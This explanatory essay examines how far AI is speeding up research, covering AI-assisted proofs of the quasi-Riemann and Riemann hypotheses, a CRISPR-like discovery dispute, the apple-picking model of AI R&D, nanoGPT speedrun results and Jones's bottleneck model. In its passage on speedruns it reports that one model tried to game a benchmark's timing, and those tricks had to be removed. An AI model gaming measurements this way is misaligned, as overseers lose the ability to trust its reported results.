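Buckmaster credits the basic idea to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces. If OpenAI's model drew on their published work, much of its lead came from people even if it learned nothing from Buckmaster. If OpenAI heard that Buckmaster and Alpöge were making progress, that would have helped too, by showing that the direction was worth the effort. Dated records of what OpenAI's staff asked the model to do would probably settle most of these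 questions.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result on 20 November, again with a lot of help from AI. They proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

### Approaches found with little guidance

OpenAI's next release is better evidence that AI can find its own approaches. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. These were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, mostly from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. People had posed the problems, but a single prompt usually leaves little room to guide the model as it works.

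The most celebrated of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which establishes a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

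AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed only unnoticed connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

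In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, chosen because their problems were prominent. An AI model read the proofs, picked out up to three devices from most of them, and compared these with earlier work. It found no precedent for some, but many others were established methods in a new setting. For example, one proof used a 1983 theorem from a different area of mathematics to answer a question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group F. Another used a 2009 theorem about simple computer circuits to prove a result in number theory.

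These connections resemble Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but they were much harder to use because OpenAI's model had to build long arguments to make the old theorems apply.

Xie found no new foundational theory or conjecture in the 38 groups. But OpenAI had asked the model to solve problems, not pose them, so this is limited evidence about whether it could produce either. AI also did most of the comparison with earlier work, and Xie treats the results as provisional.

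Some of the manuscripts draw on more human work than they cite. One, about the motion of charged particles, uses an idea closely related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript doesn't cite it. At least four of the results also had close predecessors by people working with or without AI.

In early November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system belonged to the startup Physical Superintelligence and ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question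 About Quantum Speedups* (2026). People had posed the problem and seen why it mattered, but the system seems to have found the approach itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reported that 60 agents tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. The mathematician James Maynard saw no route from these approaches to the full hypothesis. The attempt still produced a significant result on a related problem, and Anthropic described that result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

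The successful attempt relied on much more guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he set out to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at every point. Suppose the function can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at each point, the curve can have at most 100 points, instead of 1,000.

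Repeated zeros are hard to find in problems about whole numbers, because detecting them involves something like differentiation, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge was most struck by Claude's suggestion to use √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million.

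So Alpöge supplied the direction, and Claude contributed much of the proof, including at least one of its central ideas. But part of the lead came from another AI. Alpöge's timeline begins with a Stepanov-style argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because the work needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. The failed attempt in August gives this argument some support, but that attempt came before OpenAI's October results, and Anthropic may have used a weaker model or less computing power. A fairer comparison would give the November model those results but no help from Alpöge.

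People might also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it, human intelligence was enough, and AI only produced a proof sooner.

### Missing intelligence or a stock of human leads

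The case that intelligence was the missing input rests on how long the ingredients had been available. The theorem that OpenAI's model applied to Thompson's group had been in print for 43 years, and one of the main tools in its quasi-Riemann proof dates from 1977. The remaining work required no more evidence, but someone had to see how the existing pieces fitted together and then carry out a very long argument.

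Several of OpenAI's manuscripts build on newer work, including preprints from 2025 and 2026, so people may have been close to the same results. It's also hard to separate intelligence from AI's other advantages. A model trained on most of mathematics can find connections that a cleverer person who has read less would miss, and 10,000 agents can try far more ideas than a university department. Mathematics lacked thinking in a broad sense, which includes wide reading and many attempts as well as raw intelligence.

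On the other reading, AI has been working through leads that people had built up. People posed all these problems. The Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge and Claude disproved another famous conjecture, the Jacobian, after a colleague of Alpöge's suggested the problem. People also built most of the theory behind the proofs. If AI can't add problems and theories of its own, progress should slow once it has solved everything that existing theory can reach. That might take a while, since Erdős alone posed thousands of questions, as Quanta Magazine notes.

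The two readings are largely compatible, because a problem isn't the same as a lead. The Riemann hypothesis was a famous problem for 167 years, but mathematicians had no agreed way to attack it. AI produced new leads that worked by connecting old theorems to problems that nobody had used them on. This is strong evidence that intelligence can create leads, at least in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI could keep the subject going if people stopped supplying problems and theories.

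In March Tao expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. AI has clearly made new connections. It is harder to judge whether AI has also created a new type of mathematics, because mathematicians are still trying to understand the Riemann proof. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

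Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) finished checking the whole proof by computer the next day, but his 265-page guide for human readers still assumes thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. By 25 November, a 76,000-line version of the computer proof existed. It is less than 0.5% of the original length, which should make the main ideas easier to find.

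### Whether mathematicians take up AI's ideas

Checking whether AI starts lines of research that mathematicians then pursue would be the clearest way to separate the two readings, and there are early signs that it does. Within two weeks of OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, Cureton and Thorner had extended it to a much wider family of functions, for which they ruled out zeros above 31/32. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions* (Liu, 2026) then lowered that limit to about 0.875. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026) replaced one of the proof's main ingredients, which made the proof shorter and easier to read but gave a much weaker limit of 599/600.

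These papers show that people can understand an AI's method well enough to change it. They are weaker evidence that AI opened a new field, because they stay close to the original problem. Liu also used AI to search for better limits, so some of the follow-up came from AI. The proof by Alpöge and Claude soon surpassed much of this work.

A method that solves problems it wasn't designed for would be more impressive. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proved a limit on what circuits with three layers can compute, and Xie used a lemma from it to prove limits for circuits of any fixed depth. That goes beyond the original result, though not very far. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom found no fundamentally new geometric tools in the unit-distance proof, but expected number theorists to try related ideas on other open problems in geometry. If they succeed, AI will have supplied a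 lead for a group of problems.

Mathematicians could also ask AI to propose conjectures and record which ones others are still working on five years later. They would need to compare these with conjectures by people, since most of those presumably attract little interest too. The pace of discovery will provide evidence sooner. If AI is using up a stock of human leads, a model of fixed ability should need more computing power for each further solution, and new solutions shouldn't open up many new problems. If AI can replenish the stock, AI and people should start to solve problems that AI posed.

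Another test would be to train a model without the papers by Dunn and Radziwiłł and see whether it still proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If it reinvented their techniques, it wouldn't have needed people to supply those leads. This would be expensive, and later papers that use the same techniques would have to be left out too.

### An enzyme system and fields that need experiments

A discovery in biology gives some idea of how far these results carry over to other sciences. Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR.

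Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

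If the two groups worked independently, they made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that it was ready to be found. If people steered Claude towards it, they supplied part of the lead. In both cases the DNA sequences were already in databases, so finding the system took no new experiments, though it relied on other scientists having collected and sequenced the DNA. The search took less than a day. Experiments then became the constraint, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and biologists usually have to answer such questions in a laboratory.

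Wrong ideas are also much cheaper to test in mathematics. The 650 that failed in August used only computing time. If each had been a drug that cost $100 million to test, the failures would have cost $65 billion. An AI that could tell good ideas from bad ones before testing would waste far less, but forecasting which experiments will work is still one of AI's weaker skills.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if Yudkowsky is right, much depends on how long a test takes and what it costs. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, while a clinical trial takes years, so an AI that learns by trial and error would get far less practice in medicine. The mathematical results should therefore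 carry over best to theoretical physics, algorithm design and searches of existing data, and they are a poor guide to how fast AI could find a treatment for ageing.

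## A model in which ability decides which ideas are within reach

Anthropic's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in August, failed. Perhaps more agents would have succeeded, or perhaps the proof was out of reach for that model, however many copies worked on it. In the simplest formula for progress, a more capable researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, so only the first explanation is possible.

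*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the second possibility. In the model, ideas hang at different heights, like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An AI agent is cheaper and picks faster, but can only reach ideas below a certain height. At first it makes quicker progress than people, but it then runs out of ideas within its reach, while people carry on.

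### The equation and an example

The model keeps track of the share of ideas that nobody has found yet:

ideas remaining = h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the height the agent can reach. Ideas are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so h is also the share of ideas within its reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds ideas per unit of spending. The first term covers the low ideas, which both can find, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find. The exponentials mean that each unit of spending yields a fixed fraction of the ideas left within reach, so further spending yields fewer ideas as they run out.

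Suppose the agent reaches 60% of ideas (h = 0.6) and searches at a rate of 1, while people search at a rate of 0.1. At the start, money spent on agents finds ideas at a rate of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, six times the rate for people. But the agents' advantage shrinks as the low ideas run out. Agents and people become equally good value when spending on agents reaches

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h)r_H)]

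which in this case is ln 13.5, or 2.6 units. By then about 44% of ideas remain, and nearly all of them are high ones. From that point it pays to spend only on people.

If agents and people instead worked separately on identical trees with equal budgets, the agents would lead until each side had spent about 9.2 units, and people would lead after that.

### More copies or a better agent

A laboratory that has already spent 2.6 units on agents could spend another 2.6 in several ways:

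| Next 2.6 units spent on | Ideas remaining afterwards |
|---|---|
| More copies of the same agent | 40% |
| People | 34% |
| A better agent that reaches 80% of ideas | 22% |

More copies barely help, and no amount of spending on them would bring the figure below 40%. The better agent brings a new burst of progress because nobody has yet explored the ideas between 0.6 and 0.8. But after about 2.4 units, people are better value again, and they still find roughly 10% of the remaining ideas per unit, as they did before agents existed. Each generation of agents therefore causes a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice because companies release new models so often.

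Most growth models treat knowledge as a single quantity, so they don't capture whether the remaining ideas are easy or hard for a particular researcher. The same is true of Kortum's search model, which tracks only the best idea so far. In such a model, an agent that starts out six times as productive as a person always counts as six people, and enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Ten units spent on these agents would leave only 0.25% of ideas unfound, compared with 40% in the apple-picking model.

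In this model, whether a field has run out of leads depends on the ability of the agent searching it. After ten units of spending, the first agent has almost none left, so more copies of it would help little. A better agent would still find plenty in the same field at that point. If the model is right, greater ability increases the supply of leads, which the sceptics' argument denies. But the model assumes this, so support for it has to come from evidence that agents do hit a ceiling and that better ones get past it.

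### AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and the nanoGPT speedrun

Cunningham and Shetty collected examples of agents that improved on the best human work, mostly in shallow ways. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, sped up one of the programs used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. These are valuable savings, though METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the 23% speed-up shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.

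In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model, a project he called autoresearch. Each test took about five minutes on one chip. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but that they weren't groundbreaking research. Many were small adjustments to settings, and some only changed the random seed, which affects a training run's results only by chance.

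The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. AI systems contributed to four of them, including one that saved about 1.2% and another that saved 0.9%. Muon, a training method that people invented for the competition, saved 21%, and companies have since used it on models thousands of times larger.

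That comparison is unfair to AI because Muon was only the third record, when there was far more left to gain. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records and rated the four AI contributions as shallow or moderate, but they looked much like other recent records. Four cases are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. Shallow ideas can also add up. Shallow and moderate ones together made training about 21 times as fast, while the deeper ones added a further factor of about 1.5.

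Terence Tao makes a similar comparison for mathematics. He likens AI tools to jumping machines that mathematicians have released in a mountain range. The machines can jump two metres, higher than any person, and they soon reached the top of all the lowest walls. Tao expected better models to reach the top of a few more. At the time, AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, and about six hundred remained unsolved.

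Tao describes people differently than Cunningham and Shetty do. In his account, people can't jump as high as the machines but get further by climbing slowly and marking the route, whereas the machines either succeed or leave nothing useful behind. If he's right, an AI that learned to make partial progress could reach much higher without getting better at single leaps.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional could in about a week or a month (they give both figures). Running the agent twice would not double the progress.

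### Results since April 2026

In July, METR (2026) published a direct test by Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues. Six models tried to improve on the 78th nanoGPT record, each with up to $10,000 for computing. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be luck. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, but the competition's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of those gains.

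The researchers estimated from interviews with leading contributors that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1%. At that rate, people are better value than GPT-5.5 on budgets above $2,300, and better value than Opus 4.8 above $3,300. These figures are very rough. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the threshold for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400.

The agents' progress slowed, as the model predicts, but the newer agents didn't clearly stop making progress. Each doubling of their spending brought roughly similar gains, at least into the thousands of dollars.

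A larger comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much difference a better model makes. In this version of the competition, contestants can change only the training method and its settings, and they try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Differences in run length can't fully explain these results, because Fable 5 got further in its first 24 hours than Opus 4.8 did in its whole run. Fable 5 also saved as many steps after the first day as during it, so it was still far from its limit at that point.

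Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) gave three models 100 million tokens each per attempt to speed up a program that learns to recognise small images. The record was 1.98 seconds, set by an AI system from the company Hiverge. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 beat it in five attempts. Fable 5 cut it to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting the training on shrunken images. It also tried to game the timing, and Fulcrum had to remove those tricks to find the real gain.

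Both older models had also thought of shrinking the images, but neither tried it, and Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that existing programs already did it. They knew of the idea but lacked the judgement to test it. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, takes the apple-picking model to imply that AI lacks the research taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The apple-picking model doesn't specify why an agent misses an idea, but poor taste seems a good explanation in this case, so an agent's reach depends on more than raw intelligence.

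The public record of discoveries fits the model less well. METR found in August that people and AI were reporting software vulnerabilities much faster than before. The file-transfer program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Yet METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including nanoGPT, and called this something of a puzzle. If agents can reach ideas that people have missed, these efforts should have sped up. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or people may already have found most of the easy ones.

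Vulnerabilities may be within easy reach because they are easy to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could do work that takes experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. However, companies have also spent heavily on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, so the increase in discoveries might come from more searching as well as greater ability.

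Mathematics has changed most since Tao made his comparison. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI had solved three of the 50 hard open problems in its collection. The hundreds of results from OpenAI's new model in October look very much like the burst that the apple-picking model predicts when a better agent arrives. To confirm this, someone would have to give an older AI model the same problems and far more computing power, and see whether it still failed.

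### Objections to the model

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they left out an important effect, which is that human discoveries can bring new ideas within an agent's reach. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows this happening. Over two weeks in the spring, two agents did about 10,000 training runs and reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But they relied on methods that people were publishing while the agents worked. When Prime Intellect required them to use only their own new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. People, perhaps with help from AI, have since lowered the record to 2,600.

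This could turn a single jump into a lasting acceleration. If each high idea that people found brought two others within the agents' reach, there would soon be three discoveries for every one that people made. The rate of progress would still depend on how quickly people found high ideas, unless agents' discoveries also brought new ideas within agents' reach. That may already be happening in mathematics, where an argument that OpenAI's model produced in October became the starting point for the Riemann proof.

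The model also ignores the help that agents give people with their own research. If AI doubled the rate at which people find ideas, ten units spent on people after the switch in the example would reduce the remaining ideas from 44% to 6%, instead of to 16%. People would find both high and low ideas faster. METR cautions that such help isn't guaranteed, since a 2025 experiment suggested that people can do worse with AI than without it.

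The sharp limit on an agent's reach is also unrealistic. In a review of ways to measure AI's ability, METR (2026) cites 2024 research in which the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as attempts increased 10,000-fold. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, ten attempts will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 30,000 will succeed 95% of the time. Many copies of a weak model can then replace a strong one, as long as a computer can identify the correct answer. Without such a check, the usual ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Extra copies should therefore help more in mathematics than in medicine.

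But the same METR review gives some support to the idea of reach. It quotes a 2026 finding that new generations of models improve mainly because they can do more tasks and do them more reliably, and less because they do the same tasks more cheaply.

The apple-picking model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking. Cunningham's earlier *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) argues that AI's value depends on how ideas are arranged. If good ideas are scattered at random, the number of tests limits progress, but if they follow a pattern, AI could help a great deal.

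### When AI reaches higher than people

As an agent's reach approaches that of people, the work left for people shrinks quickly. With the same search rates as before, the switch back to people comes later and later:

| Share of ideas the agent can reach | Spending on agents before switching | Ideas remaining at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 units | 44% |
| 90% | 4.4 units | 11% |
| 99% | 6.8 units | 1% |
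| 100% | no switch | – |

Once the agent can reach every idea that people can, both search for the same ideas, and models that treat knowledge as a single quantity are correct. A unit spent on agents then achieves as much as ten spent on people, so enough people could still match any number of agents.

Human ability may limit which ideas people can find. Suppose a field contains 150 ideas and people can reach only 100 of them. A superhuman AI that can reach 120 would find 20 that no number of people could. More copies of that AI would find the same 120 sooner, but finding the other 30 would require a more capable successor. In AI research, some of the ideas the AI found might help to build that successor.

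Comparisons with people also stop working at this point. METR's dollar figures mark the budget at which people catch up with an agent, and no such budget exists if people never catch up. A cost ratio, such as TasteVal's compute multiplier, still works for ideas that both can find, but not for the other 20, which people couldn't find on any budget.

It is very hard to tell whether an idea is out of human reach or people haven't found it yet. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis may have been within human reach, since Alpöge chose the direction of the proof and Masullo may yet finish a proof of his own.

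## How much faster research goes when AI does only some of the tasks

An AI that finds ideas no human could may still depend on people to run the experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones models research in which AI does some tasks, perhaps infinitely well, while people and other machines do the rest. His main result is that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

### Research as a set of tasks

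Jones treats research as a large number of tasks that all contribute to one outcome, such as a faster chip or a new cancer drug. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task when it gives more output per dollar than a person would.

Leaving out a constant, his idea production function is

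Ż = Z^(1 − β) × [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Z measures the outcome, Ż is how much it improves per year, and r is the output at each task. The first part has the same meaning as in the simplest formula for progress. The second part replaces the number of researchers with a kind of average over the tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines which kind:

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
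|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 50.5 | infinite |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | infinite |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The lowest value | 1 | 1 |

If θ is 1, excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. If θ is −1, a laboratory that becomes infinitely good at half its tasks only doubles its output, because the other half limit it. Jones (2026) makes this point about bottlenecks in *AI in Research & Development*, presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

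The effect of AI therefore depends on the automation share, on how good AI is at the tasks it does, and on θ. An ordinary average of AI's productivity gains across tasks can badly overstate the gain to research. Suppose AI becomes 100 times as productive at half of its tasks and no better at the rest. The ordinary average is about 50, but when θ is −1, research gains only as much as if AI had become 3.3 times as productive at every task. Jones makes a similar point by comparing an exam, where 98% is a very good score, with a rocket, which won't fly if 2% of its parts are missing.

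### Working out the speed-up

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between tasks to make as much progress as possible. When θ is −1, the best division gives each task money in proportion to the square root of its cost per unit of output. A task that costs four times as much gets twice the money, so the laboratory does half as much of it. The cost of a given amount of progress then works out as

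cost of progress = (average of √cost over all tasks)²

In his main example, machines do half the tasks but account for a third of the spending, roughly the share of research budgets in rich countries not spent on staff. Machine tasks therefore get half as much money as people's tasks, which means they cost a quarter as much per unit of output. If people's tasks cost 1 per unit, the average of the square roots of the two costs is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and the cost of progress is 0.75², or 0.5625.

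Now suppose machines become infinitely good at their tasks, and AI starts doing 25% of people's tasks, also infinitely well. All these tasks then cost nothing. People still do 37.5% of the total, so the average cost of a task falls to 0.375 and the cost of progress to about 0.141. The same budget buys four times as much progress.

There is a shortcut. If *u* is the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI doesn't improve, infinitely capable AI multiplies progress by 1/*u*². This gives all of Jones's figures:

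| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of today's spending on the rest | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 83% | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 67% | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of people's | 50% | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of people's | 33% | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of people's | 7% | 225 times |

The figure of 1.44 is for an AI that does only half of today's machine tasks, while instruments, buildings and materials stay as they are. Most of these gains don't require infinitely capable AI. Making all the machines 100 times as good would speed up progress by a factor of 2.04, close to the limit of 2.25.

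The 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. Better machine work makes each hour of human work produce 50% more, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also no longer has to pay for machines, so it can hire 50% more people. One laboratory could do that, but a whole field might not find enough researchers. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, the speed-ups of 2.25 and 225 would fall to 1.5 and 150.

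These are also only the initial speed-ups. If ideas get harder to find, part of the gain fades as the field advances. Suppose research budgets keep growing as before and AI provides a one-time, permanent boost that makes them 2.25 times as productive. With the β of 3.1 that Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the American economy, productivity would eventually be only about 30% higher than without AI, and its growth rate would return to normal. With their β of 0.2 for computer chips, the number of transistors would eventually be about 58 times what it would be without AI.

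Even a modest acceleration would make people much richer if it lasted. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as rich. Growth would be only 1.44 times as fast, but AI would have to keep improving or taking over more tasks to sustain that rate.

### Why a tenfold speed-up takes about half of people's tasks

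Some researchers define transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Jones takes this to mean a tenfold speed-up. For 1/*u*² to reach 10, *u*, the share of spending on unimproved tasks, must fall to about 32%. People's tasks take up 67% of spending, so AI has to take over about 53% of them. A more intelligent AI wouldn't lower that figure, because the calculation already assumes that AI is infinitely good at the tasks it takes over.

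Beyond that threshold, AI needs much less ability if it can do more tasks. To make research ten times as fast, machines have to become about 100 times as good if they do 60% of people's tasks, about ten times as good if they do 80%, and four or five times as good if they do everything. An AI that was fairly good at every task could therefore speed up research more than a brilliant one that could only think.

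The 53% threshold is probably too low, because it assumes that every microscope and building also becomes infinitely productive. Half of the machine tasks account for 17% of today's spending. If that half stays as it is, AI would have to take over about 78% of people's tasks to speed up progress tenfold. Taking over 90% of them would speed up progress about 18 times, instead of 225.

### The evidence that θ is near −1

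These figures are very sensitive to θ. The table shows what happens at other values if machines again receive a third of the spending:

| θ | Elasticity of substitution σ | Speed-up from infinitely good machines | Share of people's tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 times | 53% |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.7 times | 73% |
| −∞ | 0 | 1.5 times | 85% |

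If θ were zero or higher, infinite ability at a single task would be enough for infinite progress.

The most direct evidence comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), which compared the citations that teams received with the citation records of their members. If one member's papers typically have an impact of 10 and the other's have an impact of 1, the ordinary average is 5.5 and the harmonic average is 1.8. The teams' impact was typically closer to the harmonic average. The paper estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields of science and technology, and it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

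However, this estimate measures how well a strong researcher makes up for a weak one, not how well abundant thinking makes up for scarce experiments. The bottlenecks between tasks could be stronger than the estimate suggests, because a strong researcher can take over a weak colleague's work but a theorist can't replace a particle accelerator. They could also be weaker. A famous scientist may give a student a minor problem, and the paper then gets few citations because of the problem, not because the student held the team back.

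Jones also argues from the history of research tools that θ is below zero. If it were zero or higher, he says, progress should have exploded in the fields that use these tools. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost infinitely, yet astronomers still don't know what dark matter is, and fast computers did not transform economics.

This is good evidence against very weak bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that θ is close to −1. The gain from better calculation also depends on what share of their budgets economists spent on it beforehand. If they spent 5%, infinitely fast calculation would speed up economics by 11% when θ is −1 and by 36% when θ is −0.2. Nobody measures progress in economics well enough to distinguish between gains of these sizes, and Jones says he doesn't know what the right measure would be. Calculation takes up a large part of economists' work today, but perhaps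 only because it became so cheap.

The value of θ may also differ between fields. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates of σ, one below and one above 0.5, the value that corresponds to a θ of −1.

Experiments could settle much of this. Jones suggests starting from tests of AI that already divide research into small tasks, such as PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers and is graded on 8,316 separate tasks. Researchers could give some teams much more help with one kind of task and other teams more help with another, then see how much the finished research improves. That would measure how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, without relying on differences between people.

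### Redesigning the work and automating the rest

Jones's model keeps the list of tasks fixed, but scientists can reorganise their work around whatever becomes easier. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan compare AI with electricity in factories. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. Productivity rose sharply only decades later, when they redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Mullainathan and Rambachan think most scientists are still at the first stage, fitting AI into their existing way of working.

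If they are right, estimates of θ from past research will overstate bottlenecks. Suppose θ is −1 while laboratories keep their old methods and −0.5 once they have reorganised. Infinitely good machines would then speed up progress 2.25 times at first and 3.4 times later. That is a useful gain, but far from tenfold. To reach tenfold, laboratories would have to change the tasks themselves, for instance by replacing most animal experiments with simulations.

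New tools can also create work for people. In comments on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed particle physics but people still do a large share of the important tasks. A 2024 study by Cavalli found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

A more serious objection is that intelligence could automate the tasks that remain. In Jones's model, AI's abilities are set from outside, so a superintelligence never designs a robot to take over the laboratory work, though a real one presumably would. Once people have no tasks left, the model's limits disappear, because machines that are twice as good then produce twice as much progress. The economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy at this point, where computers can do all the work that growth requires without human help. The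 question then is how to divide finite computing power between tasks.

How soon science could get there depends mostly on physical work. A superintelligence might design a good laboratory robot in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands of copies. The model measures progress per dollar and leaves out waiting time. If a trial has to follow patients for three years, neither a robot nor a larger budget will shorten it.

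So the model is most useful for the years when AI can do some tasks but not others. It is unreliable for the years after that, and it can't be used to predict how long the first period will last.

### AI as a better way of searching

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a paper that shares its title with the Google study of how scientists use AI, start from a different picture. They think of science as a search through enormous numbers of possible combinations. AI narrows the search, while people supply the judgement. Their model has four stages, which they multiply together:

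discoveries per scientist = chance of finding a question × chance of finding an idea × chance that a test succeeds × tests per scientist

Suppose a team looking for a drug has a 50% chance each month of finding a good question, and a 20% chance of then having an idea worth pursuing. Each test has a 1% chance of success, and each scientist can run ten tests a month. The team makes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01 discoveries per scientist per month. If AI raises each test's chance of success to 10% by picking better molecules, the team makes ten times as many discoveries.

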